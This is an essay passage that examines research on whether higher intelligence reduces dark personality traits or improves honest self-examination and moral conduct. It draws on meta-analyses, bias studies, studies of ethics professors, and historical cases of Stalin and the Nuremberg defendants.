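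*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, totaling 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. It found almost no correlation between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, with correlations ranging from −0.05 to 0.03. These results support neither of two opposite theories that seem plausible: that clever people might be more exploitative because they can get away with it, or that less intelligent people might exploit others because they have fewer ways to succeed honestly.

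O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, which might hide a link if extreme cases are common in those groups. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, included them and still found a correlation of only −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. The correlation was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on a record of bad behaviour.

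Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, collected 143 studies and found much the same:

| Trait | People | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.08 |
| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.02 (not significant) |

The small link between intelligence and psychopathy came from psychopathy's impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side. Superficial charm, grandiosity and a tendency to manipulate people were unrelated to intelligence. This suggests that a more intelligent psychopath might be less reckless but no less callous. Some psychopathy tests also count a criminal record towards the score, so part of the link may simply repeat the finding about crime.

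Some evidence suggests larger effects. Michels combined the original data for 966 people from seven studies and found a correlation of −0.32 between intelligence and psychopathy. Each study alone may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. But these seven studies are a small part of the whole collection, and the average IQ in them was only 93, so they provide little evidence about very intelligent people.

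Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies online, found correlations with IQ of −0.20 for narcissism and −0.24 for sadism among 701 people, but only −0.02 for Machiavellianism. The sadism result is interesting because the large reviews did not cover that trait, though a single online sample is weak evidence.

Machiavellianism, the trait most relevant to a patient, scheming dictator, has no clear link with intelligence in any of these studies. A better understanding of other people might not reduce it much either. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025) combined studies of cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others think and feel. People high in psychopathy tended to have less of it (*r* = −0.23), but the correlation with Machiavellianism was only −0.09, so manipulators seem to understand other people nearly as well as anyone else does.

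### Gifted children

Writers who think intelligence brings goodness often cite studies of exceptionally gifted children, and *Solace* relies on several. In the 1920s the American psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of more than 1,500 children with very high IQs. On tests of trustworthiness and moral stability, the average nine-year-old in his group scored about as well as an ordinary 14-year-old. As adults, members of the group had low crime rates and were active in civic life.

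Terman's result shows only that gifted children mature early. Ordinary children reached the same scores five years later, so the tests did not show that the gifted ended up any better. Their good records as adults may have the same explanations as the Swedish crime figures, since people with secure careers have less reason to break the law.

Leta Hollingworth, another American psychologist, described children with even rarer IQs as unusually truthful and compassionate. Linda Silverman has described gifted children who defend classmates from teasing and rescue injured animals. Many children with average IQs do the same, so without a comparison group these accounts can't show that intelligence makes the difference.

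Miraca Gross, who studied exceptionally gifted children in Australia, used a more systematic measure, the Defining Issues Test. It presents moral dilemmas and asks which considerations matter most. People score higher if they give more weight to general principles than to rules or personal advantage. Two boys with IQs of 170 and 163 scored 50 and 48, compared with averages of 28.7 for high-school students and 44.1 for university students.

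These boys could recognise a principled argument, but the test did not measure whether they would follow one against their own interests. *Solace* reports that GPT-4, an AI model, scored 55.68 on the same test, and presents this as evidence that AI is becoming good. The score could equally show that a test-taker can do well by knowing what principled people say.

The essay also discusses Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167 and killed three people with homemade bombs. It attributes his crimes to childhood trauma, particularly a week in hospital isolation at nine months old. If this explanation is right, it damages the convergence claim, because it means that early trauma can outweigh very high intelligence and that the starting person matters a great deal. The same could apply to Stalin, whose father beat him when he was a boy.

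### Rising scores and falling violence

Whole societies might give better evidence than individuals. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found that average IQ scores rose steeply in about 30 countries during the twentieth century. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, a column on the Oxford Martin School's website, the science journalist Ronald Bailey notes that Americans gained about 22 points between 1932 and 2002. He also notes that the average number of international conflicts under way each year fell from six in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium.

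Bailey was answering philosophers who fear that cleverer people will build deadlier weapons. His figures show that scores can rise without more violence, but they are much weaker evidence that intelligence makes people peaceful.

The timing of the fall in violence doesn't match the rise in IQ scores. Bailey also reports that the murder rate in England fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 today, but most of that decline came long before anyone measured IQ or had reason to think it was rising. In the United States, IQ scores probably rose by about 15 points between 1932 and 1980, yet the homicide rate was at least as high in 1980 as in 1932. The Second World War and Stalin's terror also took place during the century of rising scores.

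Over the same period, countries also grew richer, police forces improved, and nuclear weapons made wars between great powers far more dangerous. Any of these changes could have reduced violence without any rise in intelligence, and greater wealth and better schooling could also have raised IQ scores. Counts of international conflicts leave out most civil wars, and the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine have killed hundreds of thousands of people since Bailey's figures end.

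We also don't know how much more intelligent people really became. By the standards of 2002, the average American of 1932 would have had an IQ of about 78. Few people believe that half the country was that slow, so some of the gain must reflect familiarity with the kind of abstract puzzle in the tests. The rise in scores is therefore weak evidence of what a real increase in intelligence would do.

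### What a large gain might do

Suppose, purely for illustration, that intelligence does reduce dark traits, and that each extra standard deviation of intelligence lowers a trait by 0.2 standard deviations. Someone starts at +3.0 on the trait, a level that about one person in 740 exceeds. Enhancement then raises this person's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points:

3.0 − (0.2 × 3) = 2.4

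About one person in 120 scores more than 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The enhanced person would be a little less cruel or domineering than before, but still more so than 99% of people, and would be far more capable. Lowering the trait to the average would take an intelligence gain of 15 standard deviations, or 225 IQ points.

The assumed effect of 0.2 is larger than the evidence supports for most of these traits. Michels found a correlation of −0.075 between intelligence and psychopathy. At that size, the same enhancement would move the person only from +3.0 to about +2.8. It would probably not change Machiavellianism at all.

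Even these figures hold only if intelligence causes the difference. The correlations come from comparing different people, most of whom grew up with the intelligence they have, which shaped their schooling, friendships and careers. An adult who suddenly became more intelligent would still have their old habits, loyalties and enemies. The calculation also gives an average, so some people could change much more than others, or get worse.

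The relationship also may not stay linear beyond the range of people alive today. It could become stronger. Michels cites earlier research that found no general link between Honesty-Humility and cognitive ability, yet the Mensa members scored well above average on Honesty-Humility. Self-selection may explain their scores, but so might moral benefits that appear mainly at the top of the range of intelligence. Some moral insights may require more ability than any human has yet had, just as following a difficult proof requires a certain level of mathematical ability.

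The relationship between intelligence and good behaviour could also reverse at much higher levels of intelligence. Intelligent people today live among others who are nearly as intelligent and can catch them lying, refuse to deal with them or send them to prison. Much of the good behaviour in these studies makes sense as a response to those risks. Someone far more intelligent than everyone else might be able to avoid them and benefit from cheating.

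## Does intelligence bring wisdom and honest self-examination?

If nobody else can catch a person cheating, he has to catch himself. Greater intelligence could make him good only if he used it to examine his own motives and notice when he believes something mainly because it suits him. Psychologists have studied whether intelligent people do this better than others, or are only better at arguing for what they already wanted to believe.

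### Reading unwelcome evidence

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes the conclusion. In the best-known experiment on how it relates to ability, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary study and asked what the results showed. One version was about a skin cream:

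| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. The largest number in the table is 223, so many people conclude that the cream works, but patients did better without it. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer supported gun control for some participants and opposed it for others.

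Most participants (59%) got the puzzle wrong. Even people in the top tenth for numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, did worse on the version about handguns (57% correct) than on the one about skin cream (75%). People were also more likely to solve the handgun version when the correct answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

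Kahan and colleagues think people stop looking once they have an answer they like. Numerate people accept a tempting wrong answer as readily as anyone else when it suits them, but when it doesn't, they look again and have the skill to find the mistake. If this is right, a more intelligent Stalin would mostly have found better arguments for what he was already doing.

The evidence for this effect now looks weak. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been very small. Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), which Persson co-wrote, describes that replication as failing to support the pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand count its result as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023).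 By their tally, one independent team had reproduced the original finding, six papers had failed to, and three had mixed results.

One of the six was *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), by Ballarini and Sloman. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters also argued that small, unrepresentative samples could miss the effect.

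Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet that objection. They checked with one of the original researchers that their sample would be representative enough, recruited 2,355 Americans, and applied the original numbers to five political topics. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and a given increase in numeracy went with the same 11-point gain whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

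Intelligence probably does not make people more partisan. More able people get more of the unwelcome answers right. This supports the convergence claim, because people who accept unwelcome facts have a better chance of correcting the beliefs behind bad conduct. But across the five topics, greater ability did not narrow the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a 2024 study, also found that numerate people were better at telling apart two studies with different results, but could not establish whether they were less inclined to favour their own side. People with darker personalities were no more biased than anyone else, so the bias isn't limited to bad people.

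Some of the bias may come from the puzzle's difficulty. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people in Britain a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it a lot. This gives some support to the case for enhancement, since a far more intelligent person might find every such table as easy to read as a percentage. But in an earlier experiment that Gustafsson and colleagues describe, making the numbers more clear-cut hardly reduced the bias.

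Stalin usually understood the evidence he rejected. The Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than his government expected, partly because of the famine. Stalin suppressed the results and had the officials who ran the census arrested.

### Noticing one's own bias

People usually think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied it in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012). Participants, including 482 undergraduates in the first study, read short descriptions of common thinking errors and rated how prone they and the average person were to each. The gap between the two ratings was, if anything, larger among people with higher cognitive ability. People with a small blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

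That study relied on participants' self-reported test scores. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested ability directly in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. In both, people who scored higher had a somewhat larger blind spot (*r* = 0.20). An earlier study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no link with verbal ability, and people with higher mathematical ability tended to have a slightly smaller blind spot, so the studies disagree.

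Perhaps intelligent people think they are less biased because they are. Mandel and colleagues checked this in their second experiment by giving 404 people tasks that could reveal six biases. Higher scorers were less biased on three of the tasks:

- They were less influenced by an irrelevant number they had just seen.
- They were less likely to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out.
- They were less likely to accept a bad argument because its conclusion was believable.

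Higher scorers were no less prone to self-serving bias, which is taking credit for successes and blaming failures on something else. This bias matters most for honest self-examination, though a single task cannot settle the matter. Higher scorers' better performance also did not explain their larger blind spots. People's views of how prone they were to a particular bias compared with others generally did little to predict how they did on the task.

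The blind spot may partly result from how researchers ask about it. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias, then rate themselves and the average participant. The description gives them good reason to rate the average participant as biased, but it doesn't establish whether they are biased themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated the average person above the middle of the scale, while only 50% rated themselves above it. Their ratings of themselves also varied more. Mandel and colleagues think this explanation fits their results better than the alternatives they tested.

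If they are right, the studies do not show that intelligent people are especially blind to their own faults. But the convergence claim depends on intelligent people being *better* at seeing their faults, and none of these experiments provides much evidence of that.

### Wise reasoning

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, measures wisdom by how people think about conflicts. In one series of studies, he and his colleagues asked people to read about disputes between ethnic groups or family members and say what would happen next and why. Raters who do not know the purpose of the study are useful here because they have to judge from the answers alone whether a person considered several points of view, admitted uncertainty, expected circumstances to change and looked for a compromise.

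In *Reasoning about Social Conflicts Improves into Old Age* (2010), older people reasoned more wisely than younger people, although they did worse on tests of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If wise reasoning were mainly a product of that ability, it should have declined with age too. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), a study of 241 Americans, those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships. Intelligence was not linked to well-being.

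These studies suggest that wise reasoning and problem-solving ability are largely separate, at least within the ordinary range. They do not rule out that wisdom requires both experience and ability, in which case an enhanced person could become very wise after a few more decades.

Grossmann and another psychologist, Ethan Kross, studied self-examination more directly. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), named after the biblical king who gave others wise advice but mismanaged his own life, reports three experiments with 693 people. Some participants thought about a problem of their own, such as a partner's infidelity, and others thought about the same problem happening to a friend. Those thinking about a friend reasoned more wisely. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants to consider their own problem as an outsider would.

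Since a simple instruction was enough, the participants must already have had the ability to reason wisely about themselves but had not used it. Someone who wants to be fair can benefit from learning the technique, but it does not make a person want to be fair.

Wise reasoning is also not enough to make someone good. A patient schemer can consider a rival's point of view, admit that he doesn't know how a struggle will end, and propose a compromise that he plans to break once he is strong enough. In the 1920s Stalin presented himself as a moderate and allied with one group of rivals against another before turning on his allies. He might score quite high on tests based on what people say about a conflict.

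### Do ethics professors behave better?

If understanding morality made people moral, professional ethicists should be unusually good. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments in the United States about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers. They also checked some of the answers against actual behaviour, for example by using voting records and by sending emails that appeared to come from students to see who replied.

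Ethicists held stricter views on some issues but did not behave clearly better on any of them. About 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields.

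Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat. Ethicists' opinions were not always stricter this time, and on some issues philosophers were more lenient than other professors.

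Professors in every department tend to be intelligent, so these studies compare clever people who have spent years studying moral arguments with clever people who have not. The extra knowledge seems to make little difference to everyday conduct. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. A person with this aim could conclude that everyone, himself included, behaves worse than he had thought, and still not change his behavior.

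Moral argument can change behaviour, though. In a 2020 study, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to read and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers could not tell which part of the teaching had worked. The drop is encouraging, but many students in the meat group kept buying meat, and buying less meat is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up power.

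### Might the change come at a higher level?

A defender of the convergence claim can reply that all these studies are about people who are not intelligent enough. Inventing excuses may take less intelligence than seeing through them. If so, people in the ordinary range could gain a lot of ability without becoming more honest with themselves, while people far beyond it could see through their own excuses as easily as an adult sees through a small child's.

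This is possible, but enhancement would probably make people better at inventing excuses too. Let *d* be a person's skill at detecting excuses, *r* the skill at making them, and *e* the effort put into looking, from 0 to 1. A simple model of the share of excuses the person catches is

share caught = ed / (ed + r)

Suppose that *d* and *r* both start at 1. Enhancement then doubles the skill at making excuses but quadruples the skill at detecting them, which is a generous assumption for the defender:

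| Effort put into looking | Caught before enhancement | Caught after enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% |
| A tenth of full effort (*e* = 0.1) | 9% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but the model shows why reaching a threshold of ability might not be enough. Someone who hardly looks for his own excuses still misses most of them, even though enhancement has made him much better at detecting them. The defender's argument works only if greater intelligence also makes people look harder, or makes their excuses so obvious that noticing them takes no effort.

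The reply is also hard to test, because a defender can always place the threshold just above the intelligence of anyone tested so far. A fair defender would say in advance roughly where the threshold lies and what should change as people approach it. If it is not far above the present range, the most intelligent people alive might already show less self-serving bias than people who are merely bright. A large study that found no such difference would weaken the reply without refuting it.

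Studying moderately enhanced people would be a better test. Researchers could ask them questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, such as whether they had earned their success or how much of a group's work they had done, and compare their answers with records and other people's judgements. If their mistakes still favoured them as much as before, but their answers to neutral questions became much more accurate, that would be strong evidence against the reply. If the self-serving mistakes shrank faster than the neutral ones, the defender would have a good case.

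### Does wisdom need intelligence plus something else?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen favours strong enhancement as a way to reduce the danger from AI, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2025) he sets out the arguments against it, not all of which he believes. One is that enhancement aimed at IQ would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous on its own but might not be so bad if the child also gained an adult's self-control.

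He also argues that being the smartest person around could make someone overconfident. They might trust their own judgement too much about when it is acceptable to break the rules, and stop listening to advice. The studies of the bias blind spot give this some support, although the link they found was small.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter argued that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. The commenter said that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risk that AI will destroy humanity, not even Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Ten years earlier, they might never have heard of the problem, but the commenter thought they no longer had that excuse. If the commenter is right, enhancement might do little for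 humanity's judgement while creating harder problems for it to deal with.

Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence is one of several rare abilities that people badly need, along with wisdom, solving deep philosophical problems, understanding others fully and organising large groups. Each requires both high intelligence and high levels of other traits that nobody has identified yet. More IQ still helps someone who has those traits a lot. Intelligence can also partly make up for missing traits, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas. For example, a very clever person with no gift for empathy can learn to understand others, but has to work very hard at it.

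He also doubted the 11 million figure because it assumes people everywhere would average 100 on tests designed for the richest and healthiest countries. Revised estimates in the discussion ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million.

Whatever the right number is, "almost none" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 people work seriously on AI risk and half of them are among the 11 million. Only one in 22,000 of the very intelligent would then work on it, compared with about one in 16 million of everyone else. The very intelligent would be more than 700 times as likely to do so, though nearly all of them would still be doing something else. These invented figures fit Benson-Tilsen's view that high intelligence helps a great deal but is rarely enough.

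The commenter's example also mixes judgement with values. Some mathematicians may have looked at the arguments about AI and found them unconvincing. Others may accept the arguments and still prefer to do mathematics, which would reflect what they care about rather than how well they think.

Another commenter wanted a "WQ" test, like an IQ test but for wisdom, so that enhancement could aim to raise both wisdom and intelligence. The commenter thought wisdom was easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genes, and that collecting enough data to guide enhancement would take too long. Benson-Tilsen was interested in measuring wisdom and thought better ideas, together with some extra intelligence, could increase it.

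His answer is a reasonable defence of enhancement, but it does not support the convergence claim. If wisdom depends on rare traits that IQ can replace only slowly and with effort, two people who gained the same 50 IQ points could end up very unequal in wisdom. The one who lacked those traits would also have to want to make up for the lack.

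## What would enhancement change in a Stalin, and in a Gandhi?

Stalin and Gandhi both left enough letters, speeches and notes for historians to judge why they made their worst decisions. If a decision was based on a false belief, a more intelligent man might have seen the mistake and decided differently. If it came from vanity or indifference to suffering, he might have done the same thing more skilfully.

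### Stalin the reader

In Open's interview *Stalin was a man of surpassing intelligence and willpower*, the historian Stephen Kotkin, author of a multi-volume biography of Stalin, argues that a man of little talent could not have held power for three decades. He thinks it is absurd to picture Stalin as a crude man who won power by low cunning, as many people do. That picture comes largely from the rivals Stalin defeated, especially Leon Trotsky, another leader of the 1917 revolution, who called him an "outstanding mediocrity".

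Stalin also read constantly. In *Stalin's Library*, Roberts (2025) estimates that Stalin owned about 25,000 books and other texts when he died. About 400 of the surviving books contain his handwritten notes, according to Getty's (2024) review of the book. Stalin studied his enemies' writings closely and changed his mind about strategy, war and diplomacy. But Roberts found no sign in the notes that Stalin ever questioned Marxism, and calls him "a fanatic with no secret doubt".

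Stalin may have expected scholars to study his notes one day, so the notes could be partly a performance. But other evidence suggests that he meant what he wrote. Applebaum (2014) reports in *Understanding Stalin*, a review of Kotkin's first volume, that Stalin justified his decisions in the same ideological language in private as in public.

Roberts comes close to the convergence claim in suggesting that Stalin might have achieved more, with less human suffering, if he had been "more intellectual and less Bolshevik" (quoted in Gray 2022, *The cult of Stalin the intellectual*). Gray answers that Stalin was already an intellectual, who read books to learn how to remake society. Gray seems to be right, because decades of reading did not make Stalin any less of a Bolshevik. Roberts's hope therefore depends on changing Stalin's commitments rather than improving his thinking.

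### Which of Stalin's crimes rested on mistakes?

The table sorts some causes of the harm Stalin did. The entries in the last column are judgements, and some are less certain than others.

| Cause | Mostly belief or character? | Likely effect of greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the grain harvest | Belief | Removes it |
| Thinking that farms had to be collective | Belief, tied to a goal | Removes it, or finds a cheaper way to collectivise |
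| Dismissing warnings of a German invasion | Belief | Probably removes it, and strengthens his rule |
| Seeing conspiracies everywhere | Both | Unclear |
| Indifference to deaths | Character, encouraged by doctrine | Mostly leaves it |
| Grudges against critics | Character | Makes him better at finding them |
| Love of power | Character | Makes him better at getting it |

The famine of 1931 to 1933 offers the best case for enhancement. In 1928 collective farms worked only about 1% of the country's arable land. Kotkin explains in the Hoover Institution's *Why does Joseph Stalin matter* (2018) that the Bolshevik leaders agreed private farming would eventually bring down a socialist government, but most of them doubted that anyone could collectivise 120 million peasants. Stalin did it by force, and between five and seven million people starved. His officials had overestimated the harvest, so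 he believed the country had more grain than it did.

Kotkin finds no evidence that Stalin meant to starve the peasants, whose grain he was exporting to pay for foreign machinery. He told The American Interest (2017) that Stalin reduced Ukraine's grain quotas or sent relief eight times, though grudgingly and too late. If Kotkin is right, even a completely selfish ruler had good reason to avoid the famine, and a Stalin who was better at forecasting might have spared millions of people without caring about them. Applebaum has argued that Stalin deliberately punished Ukraine. If so, better forecasting would only have helped him judge how harsh to be.

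The famine also involved a choice that better forecasting would not have changed. Lenin's government had accepted foreign aid during the famine of the early 1920s, but Stalin refused to admit there was a famine, which ruled out such aid. He knew people were starving and thought it more important to hide the failure.

Whether a more intelligent Stalin would have given up collective farming depends on why he wanted it. If communism was his means of giving workers a better life, learning that markets fed people better would have given him a strong reason to abandon it. If he wanted a communist state for its own sake, he would have looked for a less wasteful way to build one. As Applebaum describes it, Stalin's doctrine also let him blame any failure on blundering officials or on enemies who were fighting harder because they were losing. A much better thinker might notice that a theory that can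 explain every possible result is a poor guide to policy.

But Stalin sometimes relied on an error even after noticing it. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, claimed that each social class had its own science. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" beside this claim in a report and asked whether it applied to mathematics too, but he still promoted Lysenko.

The Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 is harder to explain as a mistake. By Kotkin's figures, about 830,000 people were executed or died under interrogation, and many were loyal officials who had helped carry out collectivisation. In *Just like that*, a review of Kotkin's second volume, Fitzpatrick (2018) stresses how firmly Kotkin rejects the idea that a crisis forced Stalin to act. Stalin faced very little open opposition and could have dismissed any official he wanted to replace.

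Stalin may have believed in some of the conspiracies. For example, he greatly overestimated Trotsky's following, even though his spy close to Trotsky sent him drafts of Trotsky's books. But he also edited prisoners' confessions, told the police what to add, and showed the results to his colleagues as proof, so he was not simply misled by the evidence. Kotkin thinks Stalin seemed to be trying to persuade himself in a rambling speech about the arrest of his top commanders. Greater intelligence might have made this self-deception harder, but it would also have helped him write more convincing confessions.

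A shrewder Stalin would probably have killed fewer people who were useful to him. The Terror wrecked his spy network in Europe, as Fitzpatrick notes, and in 1941 he dismissed repeated warnings of the German attack as disinformation. Avoiding these errors could have saved a great many Soviet lives, but it would also have left a tyrant with better spies and a stronger army.

Historians disagree about how cruel Stalin was by temperament. Roberts says he was no psychopath and that his crimes came from his ideas and politics, "not revenge or bloodlust". Gray replies by citing the execution of Nikolai Bukharin, an old comrade who had begged Stalin for poison in place of a bullet. According to a former secret service officer, guards gave Bukharin a chair and made him watch them shoot 17 of his co-defendants before they shot him. Gray takes this as cruelty for its own sake, since the public never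 saw it. The story is second-hand and so is weak evidence on its own, but Kotkin also says that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners.

Neither portrait gives the convergence claim much support. If Gray is right, Stalin enjoyed hurting people, and no fact about the world would have shown him that he was wrong to enjoy it. If Roberts is right, Stalin was clever and well read, and he killed millions of people while sincerely trying to improve the world.

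Stalin learned some of his indifference to death. The American Scholar's *Persecution Complex*, another review of Kotkin, notes that Lenin considered mercy criminal for a Bolshevik. Stalin had spent years training to be a priest, so he already knew the case for mercy well. This weakens any hope a defender of the convergence claim might have that a more intelligent Stalin would have seen through Lenin's teaching. Kotkin sees no sign that Stalin regretted the famine deaths, but criticism of collectivisation rankled him for the rest of his life.

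Power also seems to have made him worse. Kotkin told The American Interest that politics shaped Stalin's personality more than the reverse, and in the 1920s the people who worked most closely with him did not think he was a sociopath. The timing of an enhancement might therefore matter a great deal. He was an outstanding teenage student at a seminary in Tiflis (now Tbilisi), and greater intelligence might have led him to a university career. It might equally have brought him to power sooner. Open quotes Kotkin as saying that the more power Stalin gained, the more paranoid he became about it, and a greatly enhanced person could expect to gain a lot of power.

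Character made a difference even among men who shared an ideology and held the same office. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. The comparison is imperfect because both men inherited a more settled country, but it seems unlikely that they did less harm because they were cleverer than Stalin.

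### The defendants at Nuremberg

Stalin never took an IQ test, but American psychologists gave one to 21 leading Nazis before the main Nuremberg trial of 1945 and 1946. They used a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard test of the time. The average score was 128, according to The Vintage News (2016), high enough for the test's top band. Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister, scored 143, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141. Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

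These scores refute the idea that only stupid people take part in atrocities, but they are weak evidence about whether intelligence makes people more or less likely to take part. The defendants had reached the top of a modern state, and senior officials in almost any government would probably score well above average. A fair comparison would need the scores of Germans with similar careers who refused to serve the regime, and nobody has those scores.

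The group also includes three men whom the court acquitted, among them Schacht, the highest scorer. Without them, the average falls to about 127. The men took a translated test in prison while facing possible execution, so their individual scores may be off by several points in either direction.

Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded Germany's submarines, scored 138 on an IQ test. He had ordered his crews not to rescue enemy survivors. In remarks that Famous Trials reproduces, he blamed politicians for the regime's crimes and complained about sharing the dock with them. His intelligence doesn't seem to have helped him examine his own part.

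Psychologists also showed some of the prisoners Rorschach inkblots and asked what they saw. The psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale, quoted in Jewish Currents, says many of the prisoners did not appear to be psychopaths. He adds that nobody knows what a normal answer would be from a jailed minister who may soon hang. If the finding is right, though, intelligent people with fairly ordinary emotions can help run a murderous state out of ambition or loyalty.

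### Knowing the rules without caring

People with psychopathy are a harder case for the convergence claim, because even when they know the moral rules well, they may lack the feelings that more intelligence is supposed to inform.

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002) that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism, the view that morality is based on reason. One of the two versions he distinguished holds that, because of what moral words mean, anyone who truly judges an act wrong must see a reason not to do it. Nichols told students about John, a killer of normal intelligence who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% said that John really understood that it was wrong. This suggests that ordinary speakers do not use moral words the way these rationalists think, although the students could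 be mistaken about what understanding involves.

The other version is about psychology, and holds that people make moral judgements by reasoning. Nichols relied here on a study by the British psychologist James Blair. Most people, including young children, distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while talking in class would be fine with permission. In 1995 Blair compared ten psychopaths in secure hospitals with ten other offenders, and found that the psychopaths hardly drew this distinction. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong. Nichols's argument from this can be set out as follows:

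1. If moral judgement depended only on reasoning, people who reason normally would make normal moral judgements.
2. Psychopaths reason about as well as other offenders.
3. They do not make normal moral judgements.
4. So moral judgement depends on something else, most likely an emotional response to other people's distress.

Blair also considered whether psychopaths might be bad at seeing other points of view. Autistic children often find that difficult, but he found that they do distinguish moral rules from conventions. That makes a lack of feeling the more likely explanation.

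If Nichols is right, an enhancement that improves only reasoning would not supply the missing emotion. Defenders of rationalism, including the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom, deny that psychopaths reason normally. Many psychopaths look after themselves badly, as well as others, abandon their plans, and learn little from punishment. In a 1987 experiment, Joseph Newman and his colleagues had prisoners play a card game for money. Nine of the first ten cards won, eight of the next ten, and so on until none did. Psychopaths kept playing long after they should have stopped. Kennett thinks people who barely treat their own future interests as reasons are poor evidence about what a fully rational person would do.

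This is a good reply to Nichols because it removes his second premise. But it defends the convergence claim only if repairing the reasoning would also make the person care. In Newman's experiment, the psychopaths played about as well as other prisoners once the researchers made them wait five seconds after each card and showed them their running results. The pause helped them keep their money, but there is no reason to think it made them kinder. The earlier finding that intelligence goes with less impulsive psychopathy, but not with less charm or manipulation, also suggests that better reasoning need not make a person care.

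Nichols's third premise is also in doubt. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that most people considered exactly half of the acts wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners had to say which half. Those with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. This weakens Nichols's argument about how people make moral judgements, but it gives less hope than Blair's result that enhancement will reform psychopaths, since they would have little left to learn about which acts people consider wrong.

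### Would enhancement multiply cruelty?

An intelligent psychopath with good self-control may be the most dangerous kind. Althaus and Baumann, who study threats to humanity's long-term future, think a cruel, manipulative person who feels no guilt is probably more dangerous without the impulsiveness that often goes with psychopathy, because someone with self-control can plan, keep a job and avoid prison. Such people rarely receive a diagnosis, so most studies of psychopathy miss them.

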